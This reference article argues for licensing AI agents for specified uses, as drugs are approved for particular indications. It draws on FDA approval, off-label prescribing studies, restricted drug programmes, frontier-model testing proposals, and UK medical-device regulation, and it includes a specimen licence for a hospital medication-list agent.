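# Licensing AI agents for specified uses, on the model of drug approval

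## How drugs are licensed for stated uses, and the proposal for AI agents

Licensing AI agents for specified uses is a proposal to regulate AI agents roughly as governments regulate medicines. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a hospital's records software, with limited human direction. Under the proposal, a regulator would approve an agent only for stated tasks in certain kinds of institution, and would keep monitoring it for harm once it was in use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its European counterpart, the European Medicines Agency (EMA), likewise approve a medicine for particular illnesses and often for particular patients. Any other use of the same medicine falls outside the approval.

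Calls for "an FDA for AI" have circulated since at least 2023. The best-known ask for a government check on a whole AI model before its developer releases it, rather than licences for AI agents for specified uses. The AI Now Institute (2024), a policy research organisation, called the slogan a "crude formulation" and argued that it is more useful to ask how the FDA changed the drug market.

### One molecule, two approvals

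A company with a promising molecule tests it on animals and then on people. In the human trials, Phase I usually looks for basic toxicity in people who do not have the disease, and Phases II and III then examine safety and efficacy in people who do (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024, *An FDA for AI?*). Sildenafil, which Pfizer launched as Viagra, followed this order, but its intended use changed along the way. Pfizer gave it to healthy volunteers in the early 1990s, hoping to treat angina, the chest pain that comes from poor blood flow to the heart. The angina trials were disappointing, but some volunteers had reported erections, so Pfizer turned to trials in men with erectile dysfunction. The FDA approved sildenafil for that condition in March 1998.

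Most drugs that enter human testing fail, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026), and the trials take years because patients differ in age, genetics, illness and earlier treatment. A drug that looks good on a screen may help only a narrow group of patients or have a dangerous side effect.

When the trials succeed, the company compiles the results and manufacturing data into a dossier, called a "new drug application" in the United States, which the FDA uses to decide whether to approve the drug. Since 1962 US law has required evidence of efficacy as well as safety, and the company must show that the drug works under the conditions of use in its proposed label. It therefore has to name the use before anyone can judge whether the evidence is good enough. The measures of success also depend on the use. FDA staff and the manufacturer agree on "end points", which the AI Now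 Institute describes as metrics tailored to the disease. Sometimes they accept a proxy that can be measured sooner, such as tumour shrinkage instead of remission. The Viagra trials relied on a questionnaire about sexual function.

The label is the approved document that sets out a drug's indications, doses, warnings and contraindications. An indication is the condition, and often the patient group, for which the regulator has approved the drug. A contraindication is a circumstance in which the drug should not be used. Much of the label's content comes from the required trials, and the FDA reviews the draft label along with the dossier. Viagra's label lists nitrate use as a contraindication because the two drugs together can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Nitrates are a standard treatment for angina, the condition Pfizer first hoped Viagra would treat, so many angina patients must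 not take it.

In 2005 the FDA approved sildenafil again, under the name Revatio, for high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs. Pfizer had to run new trials, because the 1998 dossier for Viagra could not have settled whether the drug should be used this way. The main end point was how far patients could walk in six minutes. The approved dose was 20 milligrams three times a day, whereas a man using Viagra takes a single, usually larger dose before sex.

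The FDA approves a drug for a specific use, called an indication, because it weighs benefit against harm, and both change with the illness and the patient. As the AI Now Institute points out, a more effective drug may also have worse side effects, so the regulator has to judge safety and efficacy together. Patients and doctors accept nausea and hair loss from a drug that holds back a fatal cancer, but they wouldn't accept them from a headache pill.

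A drug licence needs a fixed molecule as well as a stated use. Carpenter and Ezell say that drug agencies regulate the molecule even more than the firm. This is partly for a statistical reason, because a regulator can pool the experience of thousands of patients only if they all took the same substance.

Once a drug is approved in the US, the seller may promote it only for its approved uses. This limit covers what companies tell physicians as well as the public, although FDA guidance lets companies share sound studies of unapproved uses with doctors. The FDA does not regulate the practice of medicine, so a physician may lawfully prescribe an approved drug for another illness, at another dose, or to a child when the trials enrolled only adults. Such off-label use, meaning use for a purpose, population or setting that the approval does not cover, is common. Most of the restraints on it come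 from outside the FDA. Carpenter and Ezell name prescribers' professional standards and the less visible threat of lawsuits.

### Testing joined to a veto

Carpenter, a political scientist who has written at length on the history of the FDA, and Ezell call the core of this system "approval regulation". They define it as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to run tests before a later step, such as putting a product on sale, and then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take that step. Both the tests and the power to refuse are necessary. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked, required developers to report certain test results to the government but did not make release depend on the results. Many ordinary business licences restrict entry to a market without requiring any experiments.

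Making approval depend on test results changes how firms behave. A regulator that can refuse approval can write detailed rules for the tests, since the firm needs the results to pass. The regulator's standard is also likely to be higher than the firm's own, so the firm tests more than it otherwise would. And because drug companies earn most from their newest products, even a profitable company has reason to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge its next one. On this account, the main expense is the experiments rather than the agency's decision.

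There is a historical argument alongside the incentive argument. The AI Now Institute draws on the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency existed that gave companies a reason to find out. If that is right, the present opacity of AI systems is a weaker objection to approval than it looks, because approval might be what reduces it. Carpenter and Ezell are more reserved. They decline to judge whether approval regulation is the best arrangement even in medicine, and their concern is with what it needs in order to work at all. They list six conditions:

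1. The regulator can identify the unit it regulates. For drugs this is the molecule, and the law helps to define it through categories such as "investigational new drug".
2. The regulator knows which firms are doing the regulated work. High costs and the need to claim patents make drug developers hard to miss.
3. Tests exist that can find and measure the risks. Toxicologists know, for example, that many drugs strain the liver, they have established ways to measure the damage, and trials are large enough to yield usable statistics.
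4. The regulator can see that testing is taking place. Any drug under study in the United States needs a status from the FDA, and hospitals, funders and outside statisticians are all involved.
5. Firms cannot easily develop or sell a product in secret. Insurance does much of the policing here, because a patient who wants the insurer to pay needs a recognised provider and a listed drug.
6. The structure of the industry and the surrounding institutions keep the other five in place. There are few enough drug companies to keep track of, and the medical professions enforce standards of their own.

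Regulation itself partly creates several of these conditions. For example, it created the category of "investigational new drug". Carpenter and Ezell judged in 2024 that the most advanced AI models fitted the conditions poorly, mainly because developers and others can keep modifying a model after it is tested, but they warned against concluding that such regulation is impossible. The fit might improve as test methods and the industry mature.

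### Proposals to approve whole models

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, suggested at a 2023 congressional hearing "an FDA-like regulatory regime for AI that evaluates large-scale deployment". Releasing an AI system to a great many people would trigger a review of that system.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, took up the same idea on a podcast that aired on October 6, 2026. *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports his argument that a company cannot invent a drug and sell it without first persuading the FDA, at a cost on the order of a billion dollars, and that AI should face at least that requirement. 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) emphasizes the burden of proof in the same interview. Developers now tend to release first and repair later, and Hinton wants them to produce evidence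 and submit to independent evaluation before release. He also said his guess was that a year or two remained before matters became much worse.

The most detailed of these proposals comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he abandoned the company's earlier view that disclosure rules were enough for the time being. He argues that the risks are now here and that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, should go through mandatory testing as aircraft do. The requirement would apply to models above a threshold of compute, the amount of calculation that goes into them. A qualified third party would test each model for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of human control over the system, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency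 or a private body that the government authorises and inspects. If the tests showed unacceptable risk, the government could block or deter deployment. Amodei would limit that power to the four risks and add protections against political favouritism.

Anthropic's proposal is approval regulation in Carpenter and Ezell's sense because it includes both a test and a veto. OpenAI's rival proposal, published eight days earlier, does not qualify. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI's evaluator cannot stop a deployment, which is the key difference. Both companies would be subject to any resulting rule, so neither is disinterested, but Amodei's position gains some credibility because the government could use the power he is asking for against Anthropic.

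Amodei thinks drugs, cars and aeroplanes are the right comparison for frontier models, but he would base the agency that regulates them on the Federal Aviation Administration. He is impatient with drug regulators. By his figures, a drug candidate typically spends seven to eight years in the FDA's or the EMA's pipeline, and he fears that such agencies will be overwhelmed by the number of new treatments that AI makes possible. The same worry applies to any scheme that requires a separate approval for each use of an agent.

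US federal policy does not so far require approval for AI models. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order directs officials to build a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattack and defence, and has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models.

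That clause does not authorise a licensing requirement, but it does not forbid one either, so Congress could still enact one. It covers the development, publication, release and distribution of models, and does not address whether a hospital needs permission before it lets an agent change prescriptions. Amodei welcomed the order as an incremental step and asked for more.

### What the proposal for agents is

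The proposal would have regulators license AI agents for specific uses, as they approve drugs for specific indications. A regulator would grant a context-specific licence, which permits an agent to be deployed only for stated tasks, in stated kinds of institution and under stated safeguards. The applicant would submit a safety case, a structured argument, based on evidence, that the system is safe enough in that setting. After granting the licence, the regulator would monitor what happens and could tighten, widen or withdraw it.

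Suppose a developer builds an agent that can read patient records, draft orders and message staff. A licence might allow it to check patients' medication lists on admission, in hospitals where a pharmacist is on duty and confirms each change. Using the agent to plan discharges would be off-label, and so would using it to check medication lists in a nursing home with no pharmacist. Both the developer and the deployer, the institution that uses the agent, would have to know which uses the licence covered.

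Approving a model and licensing a use address different dangers. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the danger exists wherever a malicious person can access the model, and a licence for managing medication lists in hospitals doesn't reduce it. An agent that confuses two similar drug names is dangerous only where it handles prescriptions, and a review of the four risks on Amodei's list would probably miss the fault. A country could sensibly adopt both kinds of rule or just one.

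The drug model has an advantage for the second kind of danger because it licenses specific uses. The AI Now Institute observes that the FDA's enforcement is most intense at the particular end application, where checking safety and effectiveness is manageable, and that a general-purpose system is hard to evaluate because nobody knows the full range of its uses. Naming the use narrows that range and helps testers choose which outcome to measure, such as the six-minute walk for Revatio. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that where deployers make choices that change the risk, such as adding their own safeguards or monitoring, regulators may want to approve what deployers do, instead of or as well as what developers do.

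They also acknowledge that a hospital has less expertise in testing AI than the company that built the model, and lacks the company's confidential information. Drug law partly addresses this problem through the drug master file, which the AI Now Institute mentions in passing. An ingredient supplier can submit confidential details to the FDA, and a drug maker can rely on that file in its own application without reading it. A model developer could do the same for the many institutions that apply to use its model. This would help with confidentiality, but it would not give a small clinic the staff to run a trial.

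In a similar proposal for medicine, the physician Eric Bressman and colleagues want clinical AI to be licensed much as doctors are, with rigorous training before release, according to Awesome Capital's *Should The FDA Require “Clinical Licensure” of AI Tools For Doctors?* (2026). They compare the AI to a prescribing doctor, while a context-specific licence treats it more like a drug. Either comparison is defensible for an agent that acts with little supervision.

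Monitoring has the poorest record of any part of the drug model. The FDA has the most power over a company while the company is waiting for permission to sell, and the AI Now Institute finds that this power drops significantly afterwards. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of the drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies. A licensing scheme that approved agents on modest evidence and counted on later data to correct mistakes would depend on the same kind of monitoring.

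The proposal also differs greatly from drug law in whom it restricts. A drug's indication restricts the company that sells it, but doctors may prescribe the drug for other uses. A context-specific licence would also restrict the deployer, so a hospital that moved its agent to an unlisted task would be in breach, even if it had good reasons. Doctors are allowed this discretion because they belong to a trained profession with its own standards and liabilities. Carpenter and Ezell judged in 2024 that comparable institutions for AI were still at an early stage.

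## Off-label use and restricted settings in medicine

A drug's label binds the company that sells it, but for most drugs US doctors may legally depart from the label on purpose, population, dose or setting. *Informed Consent and Shared Decision-Making* quotes the Supreme Court's description of off-label prescribing as an "accepted and necessary corollary" of the FDA's mission. Doctors depart from the label on setting less often, because most labels do not specify where the patient must take the drug, but these departures matter most for a scheme that would license AI agents by institution.

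Off-label use differs from misuse, which involves no medical judgement, such as crushing a painkiller to get high or taking a relative's tablets. It also differs from off-label promotion by companies. A sales representative who urges doctors to prescribe an epilepsy drug for an unapproved kind of pain may be breaking the law, even though a doctor who takes the advice is not. Some off-label uses are not mentioned on the label, while others are contraindicated, meaning that the label warns against them. Doctors can lawfully prescribe in both cases, but in the second they do so despite a known danger rather than an unexamined one.

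### How common off-label prescribing is

*Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006) gives the most widely cited estimate of off-label prescribing. It covers 160 commonly prescribed drugs, using nationally representative US data from 2001 that linked each drug to the diagnosis. About 150 million uses, or 21% of the total, were off-label, and 73% of those had little or no scientific support.

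Off-label rates vary widely between drugs. Doctors prescribed gabapentin, an epilepsy drug, off-label 83% of the time, and the antidepressant amitriptyline 81% of the time. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's summary of the study reports that only 4% of off-label uses of psychiatric drugs had strong support. Diabetes treatments were the only class in which unsupported off-label use was not more common than supported off-label use.

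*Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use* (2025) puts the off-label share at 25% of prescription uses among Americans living outside institutions from 2016 to 2021, close to the older estimate. It also classes 54% of uses as contraindicated, though its authors knew of no comparable estimate. People who used drugs off-label or against a contraindication were in worse health and used more medical care. But sicker people also take more drugs and run out of approved options sooner, so the link is weak evidence that the prescribing harmed them.

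Off-label use is much more common where trials are scarce or patients are desperate. *Influence of data disclosures on physician decisions about off-label uses* cites estimates that 50% to 75% of cancer therapies are used off-label, and a large study in which 62% of children's outpatient visits led to an off-label prescription. Companies have historically left children and pregnant women out of trials, so doctors often have no approved drug to give them. Off-label use can also start soon after a drug is approved. *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending* cites research by Berger and colleagues in which it made up as much as 43% of prescriptions within six months of a new drug's approval.

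At least three-quarters of ordinary prescribing stays within the label. This is weak evidence that doctors obey the label, because companies have a strong incentive to seek approval for the use that will bring in the most patients.

### The Quebec study, and why it is unusual

Researchers have to estimate how much prescribing is off-label because US doctors need not record what a prescription is for. They must survey doctors or infer the purpose from diagnoses elsewhere in the patient's records. Learning whether off-label use harms people is even harder, because researchers must know the reason for each prescription and then follow the patient.

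Eguale and colleagues (2016), in *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events*, could sort prescriptions into on-label and off-label and connect each to what happened afterwards because primary care clinics in Quebec had a suitable electronic record system. The Hospitalist's *Off-label prescriptions frequently cause adverse events* explains that doctors there had to enter the reason for every new prescription, the reason for any change of dose or decision to stop, and the nature of any adverse event.

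Researchers followed 46,021 adults who received 151,305 new prescriptions between 2005 and 2009. Of these prescriptions, 11.8% were off-label, and 80.9% of the off-label ones lacked strong scientific evidence. The researchers counted adverse events that led to the drug being stopped, and found 3,484. The table gives the rates of these events, with hazard ratios that adjust for differences between patients and drugs. A ratio of 1.44 means a 44% higher rate than on-label use.

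| Type of use | Adverse events per 10,000 person-months | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| On-label | 12.5 | 1 (baseline) |
| All off-label | 19.7 | 1.44 (1.30–1.60) |
| Off-label without strong evidence | 21.7 | 1.54 (1.37–1.72) |
| Off-label with strong evidence | 13.2 | 1.10 (0.88–1.38) |

The absolute difference is modest. Before adjustment, there was about one additional event for every 116 years of off-label treatment. The events included hallucinations in patients who took trazodone for insomnia and weight gain in patients who took olanzapine for depression.

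The last row, which matters most for designing a licence, shows that off-label use backed by good evidence was about as safe as approved use, although the interval includes a moderately higher risk. The danger therefore seems to come more from missing evidence than from off-label use itself. The study was observational, and adjustment can't remove every difference between patients who get a drug off-label and those who don't. Recorded events also rose with continuity of care, perhaps because doctors who know their patients notice more of them.

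Other evidence is less clear. *Safety of Off-Label Pharmacological Treatment in Pediatric Neuropsychiatric Disorders* followed 230 patients at an Italian children's hospital and found adverse reactions with 13.4% of on-label prescriptions and 13.0% of off-label ones. Children taking two or three off-label drugs at once had much higher odds of a reaction, but the numbers were small, and those children may have been the most ill.

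### A drug that patients may take only in a certified clinic

For a few drugs, the FDA requires safeguards beyond the label. A 2007 law lets it require a company to run a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), a safety programme for a drug whose benefits would not otherwise outweigh its risks. The strictest programmes restrict distribution to certified prescribers, pharmacies or care settings.

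Spravato, a nasal spray for depression that has not responded to other treatment, is a clear example. Its active ingredient, esketamine, can cause heavy sedation and dissociation, a feeling of detachment from oneself or one's surroundings, and people may also abuse it. In its March 2019 approval letter, the FDA concluded that it could approve the drug only with restrictions on where and how patients receive it. The programme works as follows:

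1. A clinic or hospital becomes certified. It names an authorised representative, trains the relevant staff and documents its procedures, including how it will make sure that no patient takes the spray home.
2. Pharmacies become certified too. The label, as reprinted by U.S. Medicine, allows them to supply the drug only to certified care settings.
3. The clinic enrols each outpatient in a registry before treatment.
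4. The patient uses the spray while a health worker watches, and staff then monitor the patient for at least two hours.
5. The clinic completes a monitoring form. As Johnson & Johnson, the manufacturer's parent company, explains, the form asks for other medicines that might add to the sedation, the name of the health worker who did the monitoring, and the federal registration number that the site used for its certification.

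The manufacturer must then report to the FDA on how well the programme is working. It must count, among other things, uncertified sites that gave the drug, doses that went home with patients, patients whom staff did not observe for the full two hours, and sites that lost certification. It must also report how many audits it expected to carry out and how many it completed.

The programme enforces its rules mainly through the supply chain. An uncertified clinic cannot easily break them alone, because a pharmacy or another clinic would also have to break them by supplying the drug. The audits are a weaker check, because the FDA relies on a contractor that the regulated company pays, and whose audits rest at least partly on what clinics report about themselves. According to Johnson & Johnson's *SPRAVATO* (2026), the company hires the accounting firm KPMG to run the audits, and KPMG collects questionnaires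 from the sites.

FDA officials Farchione and LaCivita (2019), in *FDA discusses REMS safety programs for new drug therapy advances in depression*, presented such programmes as a way to make valuable drugs available. Without restricted distribution, Spravato would not have been approved. Its programme was still in place in June 2026, when the FDA approved a change to the workflows on the programme's website and kept the 2019 timetable for assessments.

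The restrictions in Spravato's approval letter cover the site, the monitoring and the registry, but don't specify a diagnosis. They control where a patient takes the drug much more tightly than why. This is an important gap in Spravato as a precedent for licensing agents by institution, because a context-specific licence would have to control both where an agent is used and what it is used for.

### Fast-acting fentanyl

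The FDA tried to control why and for whom doctors prescribed a group of powerful painkillers called transmucosal immediate-release fentanyl products. These are lozenges, tablets and sprays that deliver fentanyl through the lining of the mouth or nose. The FDA approved them only for sudden flares of pain in cancer patients who already take opioids around the clock and have become tolerant to them. FDA's *Questions and Answers* (2024) defines tolerance as having taken at least 60 milligrams of oral morphine a day, or an equivalent, for a week or longer. In people without this tolerance, any dose of these products can stop their breathing.

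The restricted programme began in March 2012. Prescribers and pharmacists had to take training and enrol, patients had to sign an agreement, and distributors could ship only to enrolled pharmacies. After five years, 8,151 prescribers, 42,665 pharmacies and 42,164 patients had enrolled.

*Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy* (Rollman, Heyward and colleagues, 2019) is based on 4,877 pages of documents about how the programme had gone, obtained through a freedom of information request. For the first three years, the programme's main measure was a survey of what people knew. The manufacturers and the FDA had agreed that 65% correct answers would show adequate understanding, and the results were well above that. After a year, 87.4% of prescribers surveyed knew that the drugs were contraindicated in patients without opioid tolerance. But only about 6% of the prescribers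 contacted over the five years had completed a survey before it closed, and the FDA had set no numerical target for the outcome that mattered, the number of unsuitable patients who got the drugs.

In August 2015, the FDA asked for an analysis of insurance claims. The manufacturers reported that December that 12,916 of 25,322 patients, or 51%, had not been tolerant to opioids. A year later they gave a range of 34.6% to 55.4%, depending on the product. Of the doctors surveyed in the fourth year, 34.2% also reported prescribing the drugs for chronic pain unrelated to cancer, an unapproved use. Most doctors evidently knew the rule about tolerance, so ignorance cannot explain much of the unsuitable prescribing.

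The programme's plan for dealing with violations listed prescribing to a patient without tolerance as a breach and allowed the manufacturers to suspend or remove the prescriber. Over the five years the manufacturers reported no such breach and removed nobody for inappropriate prescribing. The evidence was in the insurance claims, but the manufacturers looked for violations in call-centre reports, the programme's own database and similar sources.

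The FDA also weakened one of the checks. The original form required the doctor to attest, "My patient is opioid tolerant." After manufacturers and some doctors complained that the requirements constrained clinical judgement, the agency replaced this with a statement that the doctor understood what opioid tolerance meant. A doctor could truthfully sign the new version for a patient who had never taken an opioid. The agency typically took eight to ten months to respond to annual reports. In December 2017 it concluded that the programme was "not meeting its overall goal or most of the objectives".

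*Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program* (Fleischman, Auth and colleagues, 2019) reports somewhat more favourable results. It covers prescriptions that Medicare, the public insurance for older and disabled Americans, paid for between 2010 and 2014. Prescribing of the fentanyl products fell by 26.7% when the risk mitigation programme began, but started to rise again about a year later. Before the programme, an average of 30% of first prescriptions went to patients without known tolerance. That share fell by about a fifth at the launch and kept falling, even as total prescribing rose again.

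The two studies reached different results partly because they measured tolerance differently. The manufacturers' analysis checked for a sufficient opioid prescription immediately before the fentanyl. Fleischman and colleagues searched up to 90 days back and counted patients as lacking tolerance only if their prescriptions were insufficient over every period checked. They also looked at first prescriptions in one insurance programme. So the restrictions may well have helped while still leaving thousands of patients at risk.

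The programme had less effect on why prescribers used the drugs. Fleischman and colleagues found that 72% of the prescriptions went to patients with no cancer diagnosis that year, and in their main analysis the programme's launch did not significantly change that share. The FDA never asked the manufacturers to use claims data to count such patients. Prescribers had promised to follow a rule about diagnosis, but nobody in the programme systematically checked patients' records to see whether they did.

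Rollman and colleagues submitted some of their findings to an FDA advisory meeting in August 2018, and the agency announced tighter rules the following March. *FDA Takes First Steps to Modify TIRF REMS Program* (Brennan, 2019) links the decision to the meeting and to their published study. The new rules, which the FDA approved in December 2020, moved the check to each prescription. The prescriber had to document the patient's tolerance every time. An outpatient pharmacy then had to verify it, for instance from a state prescription database or its own records, and get the programme's authorisation before dispensing the drug. Patients also went into a registry that tracked overdoses and addiction.

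This design is much closer to a real restriction, but there was little time to test it. FDA's *Transmucosal Immediate-Release Fentanyl (TIRF) Medicines* (2024) reports that manufacturers stopped all production at the end of September 2024, when fewer than 150 patients were still taking the drugs. The FDA had not asked them to stop. The tighter rules may have contributed to the collapse in use, but so may lawsuits and general alarm about opioids.

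Unsuitable prescribing also occurred outside the United States. *Appropriateness of Prescribing Transmucosal Immediate-Release Fentanyl in the Emergency Room* (Punjabi and Ramírez, 2024) reviewed 140 patients at a Madrid hospital in 2019 and 2022, after a 2018 warning about off-label use. Although 77.9% had cancer, only 32.9% met the criteria for appropriate use before they came to the hospital.

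### How unlawful promotion comes to light

One product contributed a good deal to the rebound in US prescribing. Pink Sheet's *Subsys Makes A Bad Impression On FDA REMS Panel Members* reports that prescriptions for Subsys, a fentanyl spray, were jumping while those for the other fentanyl products fell. Sales figures like these can't show that a company broke the law, even if they look suspicious, because doctors are free to prescribe off-label on their own initiative. The offence takes place in sales meetings and conversations with doctors, so employees are best placed to report it.

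Under the US False Claims Act, a private person can sue on the government's behalf over fraudulent claims on public money and keep a share of what the government recovers, usually between 15% and 30%. The suit stays secret at first while the Justice Department investigates. The law applies to drug promotion because public insurers generally pay for an off-label use only if recognised reference works support it. A company that promotes other uses causes pharmacies to bill for prescriptions that the insurer should not cover. Bribing the prescriber can also make a claim fraudulent.

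Maria Guzman, a former sales representative at Insys Therapeutics, the maker of Subsys, brought such a suit in 2013, one of five whistleblower cases against the company. The government alleged that Insys had paid doctors and nurses to prescribe Subsys, often through sham speaking fees, and had encouraged them to use it for patients without cancer. Insurers were among the few parties that asked why a patient needed the drug, and the government alleged that Insys employees lied to them about patients' diagnoses so that they would pay for the prescriptions.

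In June 2019 the Justice Department announced that Insys would pay $225 million to settle the criminal and civil investigations, including $195 million for the False Claims Act allegations. Guzman had sued almost six years earlier, and Subsys had been on sale throughout. Insys filed for bankruptcy within a week of the announcement.

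## What a licensed use would mean for an AI agent

A drug's indication can be a single line because the rest of the situation varies little. A doctor prescribes, a pharmacist dispenses, and the patient takes a known dose of a fixed molecule. Far more can vary with an agent. One hospital may let it read records while another lets it change them, and the agent's developer may replace the underlying model overnight. The fentanyl programme also showed that a restriction achieves little when nobody checks it against actual use. An agent's licensed use therefore needs a longer description than a drug's, in terms that a developer, a hospital and an inspector can all verify.

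### The parts of a licensed use

The description of a licensed use starts with the task, which is the result the agent is allowed to bring about. "Drafting a list of medicines for a pharmacist to check" is a task because it specifies what happens to the output, whereas "summarising" is only a skill. The description then names the kind of institution, which determines who is around to catch a mistake. It also names the people affected, who correspond to a drug's patient group, though many of them will never use the agent or know that it exists.

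An agent's tools and permissions cover what it can read, what it can change and whose credentials it acts under. They have no real counterpart on a drug label. The model version is the closest equivalent to a drug's molecule. If the license doesn't specify the version, nobody can tell whether earlier test results apply to the agent now running.

The remaining two parts, autonomy and human oversight, are easy to confuse. Autonomy is what the agent decides for itself, such as when to start and which steps to take. Oversight is how people check the agent's work, such as by approving each action or reviewing a sample afterwards. An agent may choose all its own steps and still have a person check every result, while a much simpler agent may run all night unsupervised.

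Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief that borrows from British law on driverless cars, combines several of these parts in one scale. It sorts agents into five levels by the breadth of their tasks, who controls when and how they act, and how much of the outside world they can reach. The brief is about who should pay for harm, and a single number may be enough for that. But a licence has to keep the parts separate, because a narrow agent that can move money and a broad one that can only read might well end up on the same level.

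### A specimen licence

The licence below is invented. It covers the hospital agent from the start of this reference, which checks patients' medication lists on admission.

| Part | Specimen wording |
|---|---|
| Task | Compare the medicines a patient took before admission with those ordered in hospital, and draft a list of differences for a pharmacist |
| Institution | Acute hospitals with electronic prescribing and a pharmacist on site whenever the agent is running |
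| People affected | Adults on general medical and surgical wards; not pregnant patients or patients receiving chemotherapy |
| Tools and permissions | May read admission notes, the family doctor's medication record and pharmacy records. May write only to a draft area. May not order, change or stop a medicine, or message patients |
| Autonomy | Starts when staff register an admission. Chooses which permitted records to consult. Stops and alerts the pharmacist if records conflict about an allergy |
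| Human oversight | A pharmacist checks each difference against its source before it enters the patient's record. The hospital tracks how long checks take and how often pharmacists correct the draft |
| Version | A named model release, with the instructions, tool connections and drug dictionary that the applicant tested. Changes only under the attached change plan |
| Excluded uses | Planning discharges, recommending doses, and any use in nursing homes |

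Software can enforce some of these lines. An agent without permission to order drugs cannot order them through the hospital's system, even if it misreads its instructions. Other lines depend on people, and the pharmacist's check is probably the weakest of these. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), Britain's regulator of medicines and devices, tested its rules for a year on seven AI products in a programme called the AI Airlock. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) warns that people may check less carefully as a product proves reliable, and suggests review time and the extent of editing as indirect signs of this. The specimen therefore requires the hospital to track both.

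The exclusions rule out some of the patients the agent might help most. Those receiving chemotherapy, for example, often have complicated medication lists. The applicant could later ask to include them by submitting a safety case for that group.

### Intended purpose in device law

The closest existing notion to a licensed use is "intended purpose", on which British medical device law is based. It consists of the manufacturer's official claims about what a device does, who uses it, in what clinical context, and how its output should influence decisions. Those claims determine whether a product is a medical device and, if so, its risk class, from I (lowest) to III, and therefore how much evidence the manufacturer needs. Manufacturers generally certify their own Class I devices, and experts advising the MHRA pointed out that nobody verifies the purpose statement when such a device enters the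 market.

On February 5, 2026, MHRA held a workshop on whether the notion still works for products built on large language models. Delegates from industry, medicine and regulation discussed two products. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* records their views, which are not agency policy.

TORTUS transcribes a consultation and writes a clinical note or referral letter, which the clinician must review before it goes into the record. Its maker, TORTUS AI, has certified it as a Class I medical device. Its declared purpose is documentation and excludes replacing a clinician's decisions about diagnosis, prescribing or treatment. If TORTUS moved into decision support, it could rise to Class IIa. According to MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Cohort*, there is no established benchmark for AI documentation tools.

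The company tried to measure how far the product strayed from its purpose, and published the results in MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026). A second language model examined passages that neither the transcript nor the clinician's typed comments supported, and judged whether each could affect a diagnosis, prescription or other clinical decision if nobody caught it. In a real-world sample of 580 notes, 39% contained such a passage when the product's two safeguards were off, and 20% did when both were on. One note recorded that the patient had no known exposure to asbestos at work. The consultation did not support this, and the statement could lead a doctor to overlook an occupational lung disease.

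These results don't show that a fifth of the notes misled anyone. An AI judge rated possible effects, the suspect passages made up only about 1% of the text, and clinicians were supposed to read every note. The company was also testing its own product.

The larger difficulty for a licence is that these figures mostly count mistakes. A note-taking tool that invents a detail is doing its licensed task badly, but one that supplies a likely diagnosis when the doctor asks is doing a different task. TORTUS has a filter against such requests. The filter reduced stray content in simulated consultations where testers had planted these requests, but it had no significant effect in real use, where clinicians rarely made them. TORTUS AI distinguishes invented content, which it regards as a risk to control, from clinically useful content that a maker designs or tolerates, which may amount to a new purpose.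 Tolerated content is the awkward case, since a company that knows its notes are shaping treatment decisions, and leaves them alone because customers like them, is not far from selling decision support.

A product with a limited enough intended purpose can fall outside medical device law. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports recent MHRA guidance that some voice tools intended solely for transcription, summaries, letters or suggested codes for a clinician to review are not medical devices under the current framework. A context-specific licence would have to work differently, so that an agent with a narrower declared purpose was permitted to do less.

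Numan's case is about planned changes. The company sells medically supervised weight-loss treatment, and its AI coach, Nu, talks to patients about diet, exercise and habits. Numan considers Nu a wellbeing tool, not a medical device. For the workshop it wrote purpose statements for four versions, each naming the purpose, the patients, the users and the setting, a layout that the specimen licence borrows:

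1. General coaching, with no additional personal data. Numan expected this to fall outside device law.
2. Coaching based on weight, steps, sleep and diet. Numan expected the same.
3. Coaching that also explains blood tests and blood pressure readings after a clinician has reviewed them. Numan expected Class I.
4. Coaching that adds trends and a memory of past conversations, with little human checking. Numan expected Class IIa.

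Most participants were comfortable with general coaching and much less comfortable with coaching that involved blood tests, but they found no precise threshold. They debated whether telling a user that her iron is low differs from telling her that she is anaemic. They also thought that "walk 10,000 steps a day", ordinary lifestyle advice for most people, could be medical advice for someone taking obesity medication.

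Participants gave some weight to disclaimers and careful verbs when they discussed wording in the abstract. But when they considered concrete versions of the product, they judged mostly by what it would do, and they agreed that example outputs were more useful than the exact wording. Numan's own material supports their view. One sample output for the fourth version recommends a gentle workout because the user mentioned having hypertension the week before. The list of risks for the same version uses this kind of recommendation as an example of a "very high" severity problem, which a safety filter should block.

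Medical device law rightly starts from the use, but it relies heavily on the maker's account of that use. The MHRA also found that features that are harmless individually can combine to make a different product. An agent's licence should therefore include examples of permitted and forbidden conduct, including whole sequences of actions.

### The EU AI Act and a bank's coding agent

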